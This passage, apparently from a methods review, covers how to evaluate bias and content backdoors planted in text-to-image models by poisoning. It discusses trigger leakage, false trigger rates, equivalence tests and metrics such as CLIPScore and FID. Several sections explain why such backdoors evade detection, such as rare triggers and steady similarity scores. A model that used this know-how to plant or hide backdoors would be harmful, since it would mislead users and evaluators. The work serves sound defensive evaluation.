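Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true bias rate of 80%, and each is tested on 50 independent pictures. The standard error is 5.7 points, so the scores will vary by chance alone. The best of the 20 will typically score about 90%, but would be expected to score about 80% on a fresh set of pictures. Scores are inflated in the same way when an attacker uses the test score to choose the number of doctored pictures or the learning rate.

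The automated system of Naseh and colleagues measures bias scores on the test set and discards models with low scores, so the scores of the models it keeps tend to be too high. The error is probably small with 6,000 pictures. If the effective sample were 900, the best of 20 equally biased checkpoints would score about 2.5 points too high at most. That hardly matters for the doctor result, but it is as large as the whole yellow-wall difference for "writing".

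The remedy is to select on one set of prompts and report on another. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) did this with a backdoor in ControlNet, an add-on that guides an image generator with an outline or other picture. Their trigger is a logo in the guiding picture. They stopped training once the attack succeeded on all 50 validation samples, then measured success on 100 separate test images. Across 12 combinations of dataset, model and share of poisoned data, the success rate on the test images ranged from 64% to 100%.

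Selection alone can't explain the 64%. The Wilson interval for 64 out of 100 is 54% to 73%. Even at a true rate of 73%, the chance of getting 50 out of 50 would be about one in 7 million, so repeated checks during training would almost never have produced that result by luck. Either that model trained to the end without reaching 100% on the validation samples, or the validation samples were easier than the test images. In both cases, the separate test set showed a weakness that "50 out of 50" would have hidden.

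New prompts are better than new seeds for this purpose, because a checkpoint that happens to suit the original prompts keeps its advantage if the evaluator changes only the seeds.

### Dividing an image budget

When the number of pictures is fixed and there are enough good prompts, using one seed per prompt gives the smallest error. The table below compares ways of dividing 6,000 pictures per model between prompts and seeds, using the yellow-wall rates for "writing" and a $\rho$ of 0.3. The paired column assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the two models' rates for each prompt.

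| Prompts × seeds | Effective sample per model | Standard error of excess bias, unpaired | Standard error of excess bias, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 × 1 | 6,000 | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 1,200 × 5 | 2,727 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 600 × 10 | 1,622 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 300 × 20 | 896 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 60 × 100 | 195 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 × 1,000 | 20 | 13.0 | 4.2 |

The choice matters less with pairing, which cancels much of the variation between prompts and leaves more of the remaining error to come from the seeds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same pattern in language models. In paired comparisons, the noise from generating different answers to a question usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question is worthwhile. On a test of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest difference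 that would count as significant from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Good prompts aren't quite free. By the prices that Naseh and colleagues give, GPT-4 wrote and expanded a training prompt for about half a cent, compared with 2 to 3 cents for a Midjourney generation. But someone still has to check that each test prompt contains the whole trigger and leaves the target feature open. If a prompt costs $c_p$ to write and check, and a pair of pictures, one from each model, costs $c_v$ to generate and judge, the best number of seeds is

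$$K^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_v} \times \frac{W}{\omega^2}}$$

$W$ is the variance between seeds within a prompt, summed over the two models, and $\omega^2$ is the variance between prompts in the true excess bias. In the yellow-wall example with pairing, $W$ is about 0.237 and $\omega^2$ about 0.010. If adding a prompt takes as much effort as generating one pair of pictures, the best number of seeds per prompt is about 5. If it takes as much as 20 pairs, the best number is about 21, close to what Naseh and colleagues used. Without pairing, $\omega^2$ is about ten times larger, and the best numbers fall to about 2 and 7.

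Five seeds per prompt is a reasonable default. In the paired column, it is only slightly less precise than a single seed, and it lets the evaluator separate variation between prompts from variation between seeds, which is impossible with one picture per prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one output per prompt can mistake random variation for an effect of the wording. Five seeds also help to find prompts on which the backdoor fails, because a prompt with a true rate of 80% would produce five pictures without the feature only about three times in 10,000.

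The number of prompts depends on the smallest difference, $\delta$, that the evaluator wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\omega^2 + W/K)}{\delta^2}$$

With five seeds, detecting a 2.5-point difference like the one for "writing" takes about 725 prompts with pairing, or nearly 1,900 if the two models' rates are uncorrelated. Detecting a 20-point difference on triggered prompts takes fewer than 50, even without pairing. Showing that a difference is negligible requires an equivalence test, which often needs even more prompts.

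Splitting the pictures equally between the classes of prompt is therefore wasteful. The four rows of the doctor grid, at 6,000 pictures each, need 24,000 pictures per model. An evaluator could give the triggered row 200 prompts with five seeds, or 1,000 pictures, and still estimate its excess bias to within about 5 points. The other three rows would then get about 1,530 prompts each. For differences like the yellow-wall one, this would cut the paired standard error from 0.9 points to 0.6.

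These calculations need estimates of $W$ and $\omega^2$, which the evaluator can get from a pilot of perhaps 50 prompts in each class, with four seeds on both models. If the evaluator changes the judge's question or the checkpoint because of the pilot, the pilot's pictures shouldn't count in the final results. An evaluator with several poisoned models and controls should spread the pictures across all of them.

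## Staying close to the clean model when the trigger is absent

A hidden backdoor has to stay inactive on ordinary prompts, such as one about a boat, and on partial triggers, such as one about a doctor who isn't reading. Naseh and colleagues state both requirements in a single sentence of their aims, but the results in their October 2024 preprint support the first fairly well and contradict the second. In the abstract of the published version, they say only that the model keeps its utility when the triggers are absent, not what happens to the bias rate.

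Each cell below gives the poisoned model's bias rate and then the clean model's, in percent. Leakage is the difference between the two.

| Target bias | Trigger words | Ordinary prompts | First word alone | Second word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female professor | professor, cinematic | 7.0 / 6.4 | 59.7 / 14.7 | 37.9 / 15.8 |
| Dark-skinned doctor | doctor, reading | 7.7 / 7.3 | 33.9 / 16.6 | 31.1 / 9.8 |
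| Old Chinese person | Chinese, eating | 14.1 / 12.2 | 42.6 / 32.1 | 29.8 / 23.1 |
| Bald president with red tie | president, writing | 0 / 0 | 18.6 / 8.5 | 1.0 / 0.3 |
| Einstein in a top hat | Einstein, writing | 4.5 / 3.5 | 13.4 / 7.8 | 6.4 / 5.4 |
| Yellow wall | president, writing | 6.8 / 6.8 | 20.4 / 19.4 | 22.9 / 20.4 |

On ordinary prompts, leakage is at most 1.0 point for five of the backdoors and 1.9 points for the old-person backdoor. The bias rate rises in all twelve tests with only one of the trigger words, although by a point or less in three of them. Naseh and colleagues write that it rises "in some cases". With "professor" alone, the poisoned model draws a woman four times as often as the clean one.

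The leakage on "reading" is odd because those prompts don't ask for a doctor. The extra dark-skinned people must mostly be readers who aren't doctors, so the model seems to have learned to associate the skin tone with reading in general.

Leakage can matter more to users than the bias on triggered prompts, because prompts with one trigger word are much more common than prompts with both. The doctor backdoor adds about 63 biased pictures per 100 prompts with both "doctor" and "reading", and 17 per 100 prompts with "doctor" alone. Leakage therefore accounts for more of the biased pictures if prompts with "doctor" alone are more than 3.6 times as common as prompts with both words. Only three of the roughly 7 million Midjourney prompts contained both, so eleven prompts with "doctor" alone would be enough. For the professor backdoor, the ratio only has to exceed 1.3.

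Naseh and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by including unbiased pictures for each single word in the training data. Adding more of these lowered the one-word bias rates considerably, while adding more poisoned pictures raised those rates, though more slowly than the rate on triggered prompts. The leakage in the table is for a training mix with 400 pictures of each type, and another mix could produce more or less. Some of the leakage may also be ordinary drift, which only a control fine-tune could separate from the effect of the poison.

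### How much of the effect needs both words

The 59.9 points of excess bias for the professor backdoor include whatever "professor" and "cinematic" would have produced separately. To remove that part, the evaluator can use a difference in differences again, this time comparing the two-word rate with the average of the one-word rates:

$$(68.5 - 48.8) - (8.6 - 15.3) = 19.7 + 6.7 = 26.4 \text{ points}$$

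By this calculation, less than half of the excess depends on both words being present. A quarter of the 26.4 points comes from the clean model, which draws fewer women when both words are present than when either appears alone.

Subtracting the average favors the attacker. If each word raised the bias rate independently, a prompt with both words would show the sum of the two effects, so a stricter test subtracts both effects. The table gives the results in percentage points.

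| Target bias | Excess bias with both words | After subtracting average one-word leakage | After subtracting the leakage of both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female professor | 59.9 | 26.4 | −7.2 |
| Dark-skinned doctor | 62.6 | 43.3 | 24.0 |
| Old Chinese person | 24.9 | 16.3 | 7.7 |
| Bald president with red tie | 52.6 | 47.2 | 41.8 |
| Einstein in a top hat | 40.5 | 37.2 | 33.9 |
| Yellow wall | 36.7 | 35.0 | 33.2 |

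For the professor backdoor, the two words together have slightly less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The odds ratio for the pair is 23, which is also below the product of the separate odds ratios, about 28 (8.6 for "professor" and 3.3 for "cinematic"). This backdoor therefore behaves much like two one-word backdoors in the same model. The president, Einstein and yellow-wall backdoors do depend on the combination, and the doctor backdoor is somewhere between.

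These subtractions assume that the prompts differ only in their trigger words, but GPT-4 wrote all the two-word prompts, while many of the one-word prompts came from real users. Some prompts of both kinds may also lack a trigger word they were meant to contain. In the requests for short and medium-length prompts with "eating" alone, six of the eight sample sentences use another word in its place, so the true leakage for "eating" could be higher than 6.7 points.

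Writing the prompts in matched sets of four would fix both problems. A set could include a doctor reading a chart by a window, a doctor holding the chart, a nurse reading it and a nurse holding it. Everything else stays the same, so the evaluator can do the subtraction within each set and average the results. Replacement words have their own associations ("nurse" will probably produce more women), so it would be sensible to vary them between sets.

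### Near misses and the false trigger rate

A two-word trigger has only two incomplete versions, but a trigger that is a whole scene has many more. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack*, the trigger is a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, and the planted target is an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. Chen and colleagues define the false trigger rate as the probability that an incomplete version of the scene activates the backdoor.

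| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| No cat | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No chase | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No butterfly | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No yard | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Three elements missing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similar scene, such as a dog chasing the butterfly | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated scene | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Stable Diffusion XL, more than a third of the results for prompts without the cat showed the backdoor's target. Unrelated prompts produced no false triggers in either model, so an evaluator who tested only those would have missed this.

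Chen and colleagues also give one overall false trigger rate for each model, 3.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.7% for Stable Diffusion XL. A simple average of the six rows with missing elements is more than twice as high, at 7.1% and 13.9%. The overall rates are probably lower because they come from different prompts. Those prompts seem to be fragments of the trigger sentences, and Chen and colleagues used fragments like these in training to teach the model when to keep the backdoor off. A model should do well on the kinds of prompts it was trained on, so the rates in the table are a better guide to what a user would see.

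The false trigger rate has no clean-model baseline. That is fine for a target such as the astronaut, but not for one that clean models also produce. For the doctor backdoor, the false trigger rate would be 33.9% on prompts with "doctor" alone, and almost half of that would be the clean model's own rate of 16.6%. For such targets, the evaluator should report leakage instead.

The false trigger rate also has to come from the same model as the attack success rate. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the training penalty that keeps the backdoor off for incomplete scenes. With no penalty, the false trigger rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 77.8%. At full strength it was 0.3%, but the attack success rate had dropped from 100% to 95.9%. The false trigger rate didn't fall steadily between those extremes. It was 3.0% at a strength of 0.5, 7.3% at 0.6 and 1.2% at 0.7. The rise at 0.6 has no obvious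 cause, so chance differences between training runs may shift the rate by several points, and a low rate from a single run could be luck.

Near-miss prompts are most informative when each changes only one thing. Some prompts in the "no cat" row, such as "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off", leave out the chase as well as the cat. A prompt in which something unnamed chases the butterfly would be a closer miss and might activate the backdoor more often.

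Similarity scores are a poor way to choose near misses. On Stable Diffusion XL, prompts without the butterfly have a CLIP similarity of 0.89 to the full trigger and a false trigger rate of 0.0%, while prompts without the cat have a similarity of 0.91 and a false trigger rate of 37.8%. Listing the parts of the trigger and removing or replacing each in turn is safer.

For the trigger words "doctor" and "reading", a good set of near misses would include synonyms, such as a physician studying a chart. This is an ordinary prompt because it contains neither word, but it is much more likely to produce the bias than a prompt about a boat. A prompt with both words but a different scene, such as a reading lamp in a doctor's office with a patient beside it, would show whether the backdoor responds to the words or to the scene they usually describe. It belongs with the triggered prompts because it contains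 the whole trigger. The evaluator should report each type of near miss separately, because an overall average depends on how many easy ones the set contains.

### When most pictures show no person

Clean Stable Diffusion XL draws a woman in only 6.4% of its pictures for ordinary prompts, probably because most of the pictures show animals, objects or landscapes.

The choice of prompts would explain this. Naseh and colleagues report using PartiPrompts, a public benchmark of more than 1,600 English prompts, to check that the poisoned model's utility stays the same on clean prompts. The ordinary bias rates probably come from the same pictures, since the results table lists them beside the utility results, but they don't say so outright. The benchmark covers many subjects because it is meant to test a model's general abilities.

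When a picture shows nobody, the judge's answer to "Is the person female?" should be no, whichever model made it. These pictures pull both bias rates toward zero and bring them closer together. The bias rate is the product of two numbers:

$$P(\text{woman}) = P(\text{person}) \times P(\text{woman} \mid \text{person})$$

The last term, the conditional rate, is the share of pictures of people that show a woman. Naseh and colleagues don't report how many pictures showed a person, so the table below uses several assumed values.

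| Share of pictures with a person | Clean model, women among people | Poisoned model, women among people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.4% | 7.0% | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 32.0% | 35.0% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 64.0% | 70.0% | 6.0 |

A leakage of 0.6 points over all pictures could thus be a shift of several points among the pictures where a shift was possible. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but a small difference over all pictures does not rule out a larger one among those pictures.

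The same problem could affect "cinematic", which users add to prompts about almost anything. If 60% of the pictures showed a person, the rise from 15.8% to 37.9% would be from 26% to 63% among pictures of people. For the yellow-wall backdoor, the denominator should instead be the pictures that show a wall.

The conditional rate also has a weakness, because poisoning can change how often the model draws people as well as what they look like. If the poisoned model adds a woman to some landscapes where the clean model draws nobody, the two conditional rates describe different sets of prompts, and comparing them mixes the two effects. Reporting the share of each model's pictures that contain a person would reveal this.

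An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing ordinary prompts in advance that each ask for one person and leave the person's sex open, so that nearly every picture belongs in the denominator for both models. For the professor backdoor, prompts about teachers, scientists and librarians would test where leakage is most likely.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

Finding no significant difference between two rates doesn't show that they are the same, though researchers often treat it as if it did. The sample may be too small to reveal a difference. With 100 independent pictures from each model, for example, bias rates of 7% and 12% are not significantly different, even though the second is about 1.7 times the first. An attacker could therefore make a leaking backdoor more likely to pass this test by generating fewer pictures.

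An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before counting, the evaluator chooses an equivalence margin, $\Delta$, the largest difference from the clean model that would be negligible. The test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large, and the data have to show otherwise. The usual method, two one-sided tests, checks both directions:

$$\frac{\hat{d} + \Delta}{\mathrm{SE}} > 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\Delta - \hat{d}}{\mathrm{SE}} > 1.645$$

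Here $\hat{d}$ is the observed difference and SE is its standard error. If both conditions hold, the evaluator can call the models equivalent within the margin at the 5% level. Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

The table below applies the test to the ordinary prompts. It assumes 6,000 independent pictures per model, so its intervals are too narrow if pictures from the same prompt resemble each other.

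| Target bias | Difference, in points | 90% interval | Within 1 point? | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald president with red tie | 0.0 | −0.05 to 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Yellow wall | 0.0 | −0.8 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Dark-skinned doctor | 0.4 | −0.4 to 1.2 | No | Yes |
| Female professor | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 | No | Yes |
| Einstein in a top hat | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | No | Yes |
| Old Chinese person | 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.9 | No | No |

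The doctor and professor results are inconclusive at a margin of one point. Neither differs significantly from the clean model, but the equivalence test doesn't establish that either is within one point of it. For Einstein and the old person, the interval for the difference excludes zero, so on these assumptions the backdoors do have a small effect even without the trigger.

Demonstrating closeness takes a lot of pictures. If the two true rates are both $p$, the number of independent pictures per model for an 80% chance of passing is

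$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.645 sets the 5% significance level. The 1.282 comes from dividing the 20% risk of failure equally between the two tests. With a bias rate of 7% and a margin of one point,

$$n = \frac{8.57 \times 2 \times 0.07 \times 0.93}{0.01^2} \approx 11{,}150$$

With 6,000 pictures per model, two identical models would pass only 38% of the time. Halving the margin quadruples the number of pictures needed, to about 45,000. A small true difference also increases the number needed. If the poisoned model leaks 0.4 points, as the doctor backdoor's rates suggest, the evaluator needs about 22,000 pictures to show that the leakage is below one point.

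The design effect raises these numbers, and running the same prompts on both models lowers them. With five seeds per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, the test at a 7% rate needs about 4,900 prompts if the two models' rates are unrelated and about 1,900 if their correlation is 0.9.

Choosing better prompts can reduce the number of pictures needed by more than any of the above. Suppose that 20% of ordinary pictures show a person. A bias rate of 7% over all pictures is then 35% among pictures of people, and a one-point margin over all pictures becomes a five-point margin among pictures of people. If every prompt asks for a person, the formula gives about 1,560 pictures per model instead of 11,150. An evaluator who considers a five-point shift among pictures of people too large would need more, but the margin would at least apply to a rate that is meaningful to users.

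The margin should be no smaller than the variation between harmless models. If control fine-tunes from separate runs typically differ by two points, an evaluator could hardly ever show that two models are within one point of each other, whether or not one is poisoned. The evaluator could set the margin from that variation, or from the number of altered pictures that would matter on a real service. Either is defensible if the evaluator sets the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough for the model to pass.

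Judging errors also make equivalence easier to show, because equal error rates on both models shrink the observed difference. With LLaVA's error rates for the top hat, a true leakage of 1.3 points would look like 1.0. Such errors make the attacker's claim harder to support in a test on triggered prompts but easier to support in an equivalence test, so the evaluator should correct the rates before applying the margin.

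An evaluator can claim that a backdoor leaks nowhere only if it passes the test on ordinary prompts and on every type of near miss. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because a single failure defeats the claim. But the chance of passing them all drops quickly as tests are added. If a perfectly specific backdoor has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it would pass all ten only 11% of the time. The chance of passing each test would have to be about 98% to bring the overall chance back to 80%.

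### What random prompts cannot reveal

Even a perfect result on ordinary prompts says almost nothing about whether a model has a backdoor. Naseh and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, and found "doctor" and "reading" together in 791 captions. If prompts contained the pair equally often, the chance of finding it at least once in 6,000 random prompts would be

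$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{791}{400{,}000{,}000}\right)^{6000} \approx 1.2\%$$

The evaluator would need about 1.5 million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger pair even once. Even then, the backdoor would not show up in the average, because at this frequency the doctor backdoor's 62.6 points of excess bias raise the bias rate over all prompts by about 0.0001 points, far less than any equivalence margin.

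A backdoored model would therefore pass the test about as often as a clean one. If the evaluator already knows that a model is poisoned, passing shows that the backdoor is stealthy, but otherwise it gives no reason to think the model is clean. The two situations are easy to confuse because the numbers in the table are the same in both.

Captions only approximate what users type. The doctor pair occurs about twice per million captions, but only 0.4 times per million Midjourney prompts. At the Midjourney rate, the chance that 6,000 random prompts include it falls to about 0.3%. For the professor backdoor, captions may instead understate how often users type the trigger. Only seven captions contain both "professor" and "cinematic", but people have little reason to use "cinematic" when captioning web pictures, whereas they use it in prompts to request a style. The relevant frequency is the one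 among prompts sent to the service where the model will run, and perhaps only its operator can count it.

Testing every pair of words isn't practical either. In the June 2024 version, Naseh and colleagues calculate that 1,000 common words give a million combinations. Ignoring word order halves that to about 500,000 pairs, which at 50 pictures each would still require 25 million pictures per model.

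Because a backdoor can leak when only part of its trigger is present, an evaluator can search faster by testing the 1,000 words one at a time. With 50 pictures per word again, this takes only 50,000 pictures per model. "Professor" would stand out, since the poisoned model draws a woman in about 30 of 50 pictures and the clean model in about 7. The evaluator would still have to guess which features to count. Some words would also show large differences by chance, so the evaluator would need to retest the suspicious ones on new prompts. This method would almost certainly miss a backdoor that leaks as little as the yellow wall, by 1.0 point on "president" and 2.5 on "writing".

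## Whether the model still does its normal job

A text-to-image model has to produce good-looking pictures that match the prompt. Poisoning can damage either ability, which would hurt users and might expose the attack. Evaluators often also measure how closely the poisoned model's pictures resemble the clean model's. Resemblance isn't part of the job, since a different picture can be just as good, but if the model's output has hardly changed, the model can't have become much worse.

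Naseh and colleagues define utility as the match between prompt and picture, and their main results measure it with CLIPScore alone. Their finding that the attack preserves utility therefore does not cover image quality. For that, they offer sample pictures, and they list generating high-quality images among the attack's remaining limitations.

### What a CLIPScore is

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for text and one for pictures. Its developers trained them together on captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. If $t$ is the embedding of the prompt and $v$ that of the picture, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

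$$\cos(t, v) = \frac{t \cdot v}{\lVert t \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues introduced the measure in *CLIPScore* (2021), where they set negative cosines to zero and multiplied the result by 2.5. Later papers use the name for the plain cosine or for 100 times the cosine. This explains most of the difference between the 0.36 that Huang reports and the 22 that Naseh and colleagues report. On the scale that runs to 100, Huang's unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 36.3, and Naseh and colleagues' clean Stable Diffusion 2 scores 22.1. These are two releases of nearly the same generator, so the remaining 14 points must come mostly from how the score was measured.

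One likely reason is that CLIP exists in several versions, whose cosines have different typical ranges. The two papers also used different prompts.

CLIPScores are not always comparable, even within one paper. Naseh and colleagues discarded every training picture whose CLIP similarity to its prompt was below 0.3, which left about 80% of them. In their later tests, the clean models' pictures average only about 0.22 on the same scale, presumably because the filter and the tests used different versions of CLIP. CLIPScores are therefore useful only for comparing models tested with the same version of CLIP and the same prompts.

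### Why a steady CLIPScore is weak evidence

The doctor backdoor of Naseh and colleagues lowers the CLIPScore on triggered prompts by only 0.1 points, and none of their other five backdoors changes it by more. For Einstein, the clean and poisoned models both score 19.9, although the poisoned one puts a top hat on him about seven times as often. Neither the hat nor the doctor's skin tone conflicts with the prompt.

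The attack's design also makes this result more likely. The poisoned training pictures had to pass the CLIP filter, so the model learned its bias from pictures that CLIP had already scored as good matches.

In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much various backdoors lower the similarity. The values below are plain cosines. The middle column appears to come from untriggered prompts on the attacked model, so it is a substitute for a clean model's score.

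| Effect of the backdoor | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed picture replaces the whole output (VillanDiffusion) | 0.2920 | 0.1979 | 0.0941 |
| A dog becomes a cat (Textual Inversion) | 0.3158 | 0.2129 | 0.1029 |
| A dog becomes a cat (BadT2I) | 0.3206 | 0.3046 | 0.0160 |
| The picture turns black and white (Rickrolling) | 0.3199 | 0.2917 | 0.0282 |
| The picture turns black and white (BadT2I) | 0.3206 | 0.3190 | 0.0016 |
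| A foreign patch appears in a corner (BadT2I) | 0.3206 | 0.3203 | 0.0003 |

BadT2I can remove all the colour from a picture, or paste part of another image into it, with almost no effect on the similarity score. When Li and colleagues used low similarity to detect BadT2I's black-and-white backdoor, they flagged 32% of the triggered prompts and 36% of the untriggered ones.

Rickrolling's version of the black-and-white backdoor lowers the score much more, but probably not because of the missing colour. Lin and colleagues found that it kept only 65.9% of the prompt's other content, compared with 90.7% for BadT2I. Rickrolling also uses an "ô" in place of an ordinary "o" as its trigger. If the evaluator doesn't restore the ordinary letter before computing the score, CLIP compares the picture with a misspelled prompt.

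In the first row of the table, replacing the whole picture lowers the score by about 9.4 points on the scale that runs to 100. The doctor backdoor lowers it by 0.1, which is about the drop we would see if one picture in a hundred ignored its prompt completely and the rest were unchanged. This comparison is rough because the two papers probably used different versions of CLIP, but it suggests that the poisoned doctor model hasn't lost much of its ability to follow prompts. It doesn't show what the model does with details that the prompt leaves open.

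In Huang's results, the module that makes pictures gloomier left the average CLIPScore slightly higher, at 0.3637 compared with 0.3633, while LLaVA rated 80.2% of the pictures as more negative than the originals.

CLIPScore is also a poor measure of how well a model renders a picture. The common versions of CLIP shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels a side, which removes fine detail. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL at half its normal width and height, which could plausibly have made its full-size pictures softer, but CLIPScore would barely change. Their clean Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL models both score 22.1 on ordinary prompts, although XL is larger and newer.

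### Asking about the prompt's contents

Lin and colleagues replace the single similarity score with a list of questions. GPT-4o, which they also use to judge attack success, picks out the objects and descriptions in a prompt, turns each into a yes-or-no question and answers it from the picture. The score is the share of yes answers. For a prompt about three black dogs running on a beach, the questions cover a dog, three dogs, three black dogs and a beach. A picture of two brown dogs on a beach would score 50%.

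On ordinary prompts, Lin and colleagues call this share the accuracy. On triggered prompts, they leave out questions about the object the attacker wants to replace and call the result the preservation success rate. When a score is low, the evaluator can check the failed questions to see what the model got wrong, which a cosine similarity doesn't show.

The questions overlap, however. In the example, a picture without the dog fails three questions, while a picture without the beach fails only one. If the attacker is replacing dogs, only the beach question is left for calculating the preservation rate, and a prompt such as "a sleeping dog" would leave none. GPT-4o also writes and answers the questions in a single run that includes the picture, so two models' pictures for the same prompt may be scored on different questions. An evaluator could avoid this by writing the questions from the prompt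 alone and using the same list for both models.

The table shows how five attacks that turn dogs into cats affected Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ordinary prompts. A lower FID is better, and LPIPS is zero when the pictures are identical to those the clean model makes from the same prompts and noise.

| Attack | Accuracy by GPT-4o | CLIPScore | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 83.4% | 27.0 | 19.3 | 0.175 |
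| BadT2I | 83.9% | 27.3 | 18.0 | 0.213 |
| Textual Inversion | 84.3% | 27.4 | 18.4 | 0.006 |
| DreamBooth | 70.9% | 24.4 | 38.3 | 0.588 |
| EvilEdit | 83.0% | 27.3 | 17.7 | 0.178 |

The preprint has no row for an unattacked model, in the main text or the appendix. An accuracy of 83% could therefore mean no damage, if the unattacked model also scores 83%, or serious damage, if it scores 95%.

The clean model's accuracy and FID can be estimated from the Textual Inversion row. That model's LPIPS is almost zero, so on ordinary prompts it makes nearly the same pictures as the clean one. The clean model's accuracy should therefore be about 84.3% and its FID about 18.4. Compared with these estimates, Rickrolling, BadT2I and EvilEdit lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and only DreamBooth did obvious harm. All four measures show the harm from DreamBooth, so they can detect damage when it is large.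 The estimate is no substitute for running the clean model, which would have taken the least work of any row in the table.

Rickrolling and EvilEdit have about the same accuracy on ordinary prompts, but on triggered prompts Rickrolling preserves only 5.5% of the other content, while EvilEdit preserves about 85%. Rickrolling preserves so little because Lin and colleagues set it up to treat every triggered prompt as "A photo of a cat". A triggered prompt for a dog in a canoe would produce a cat, probably without the canoe.

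A high preservation rate can also mean that the attack failed. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, BadT2I's success rate falls from 40.3% to 8.3%, while its preservation rate rises from 82.2% to 92.0%. The backdoor presumably did nothing in most of those pictures, so it didn't disturb the rest of the scene. Calculating preservation only for pictures that show the target would separate failed attacks from those that change the target and preserve everything else. The clean model needs a score on the same questions, because clean models also leave things out.

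Models with bias backdoors pass these tests easily. If the prompt is for a doctor reading a chart, the questions cover the doctor, the chart and the reading, and an image of a dark-skinned doctor reading a chart satisfies all three. The tests are still worth running because they can catch side effects. If the poisoned model learned from pictures of doctors in libraries, it might start to replace a requested hospital corridor with bookshelves, and the image would fail the question about the corridor.

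### Image quality and FID

The Fréchet Inception Distance compares two sets of pictures, usually a model's output and a set of photographs. A network called Inception, trained to classify photographs by object, converts each picture into 2,048 numbers. The evaluator calculates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those numbers for each set, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

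Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is large when the average pictures differ, and the second is large when the variety differs, for instance because one model keeps producing the same few compositions. The distance is zero if the two sets have the same mean and covariance, even if individual pictures in one set are ugly.

With a limited number of pictures, FID comes out too high on average. The first term shows why. Sample means vary by chance, so with $N$ pictures in each set the expected squared distance between them is

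$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_1) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)}{N}$$

The extra part is positive even when the two sets come from the same model, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The covariance term has its own bias, which is harder to write down.

Evaluators should therefore use the same number of pictures for both models, and the same reference photographs. Even then, the models can be ranked in the wrong order, because *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and Where to Find Them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2020) showed that the bias in FID depends on the generator. In an invented example, suppose that with $N$ pictures the clean model's FID is $15 + 20{,}000/N$ and the poisoned model's is $15.5 + 10{,}000/N$. With 10,000 pictures each, the poisoned model looks better, scoring 16.5 against 17, although with unlimited pictures it would score worse, at 15.5 against 15.

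| Pictures per model | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 19.0 | 17.5 |
| 50,000 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| Unlimited | 15.0 | 15.5 |

The poisoned model looks better at 5,000 pictures but is actually slightly worse. This error could matter for backdoors, because fine-tuning on a small set of similar pictures may reduce a model's variety. Less variety makes the trace in the formula for the means smaller, which reduces the bias in FID. Chong and Forsyth correct for this bias by calculating FID at several sample sizes, plotting it against $1/N$ and extending the line to $1/N = 0$.

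Like CLIPScores, FID values from different papers can't be compared directly. Huang reports 39.3 for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 5,000 pictures of people. The Textual Inversion model, which is close to a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5, scores 18.4 on 10,000 pictures of many subjects. Because the two sets of pictures differ in size and subject, these scores don't show that the newer model is worse.

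The choice of reference set changes what FID measures. With photographs as the reference, the evaluator calculates one FID for each model and compares the two. This works reasonably well if the model's job is to imitate photographs. But a model fine-tuned on Midjourney pictures may produce images that look less like photographs and that its users like more.

Comparing the poisoned model's pictures directly with the clean model's gives a single distance that measures change in either direction. Comparing each model's pictures with photographs can miss a change. For example, if the clean model draws people who are on average ten years younger than those in the photographs, and the poisoned model draws them ten years older, the two models could have similar distances to the photographs and still be far from each other. The distance between two batches of the clean model's pictures, made with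 different seeds, shows how large a value to expect when nothing has changed.

### KID and CMMD

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues introduced in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), avoids the sample-size bias. It uses the same Inception features but compares pictures in pairs, with a function $k$ that is larger for more similar pictures:

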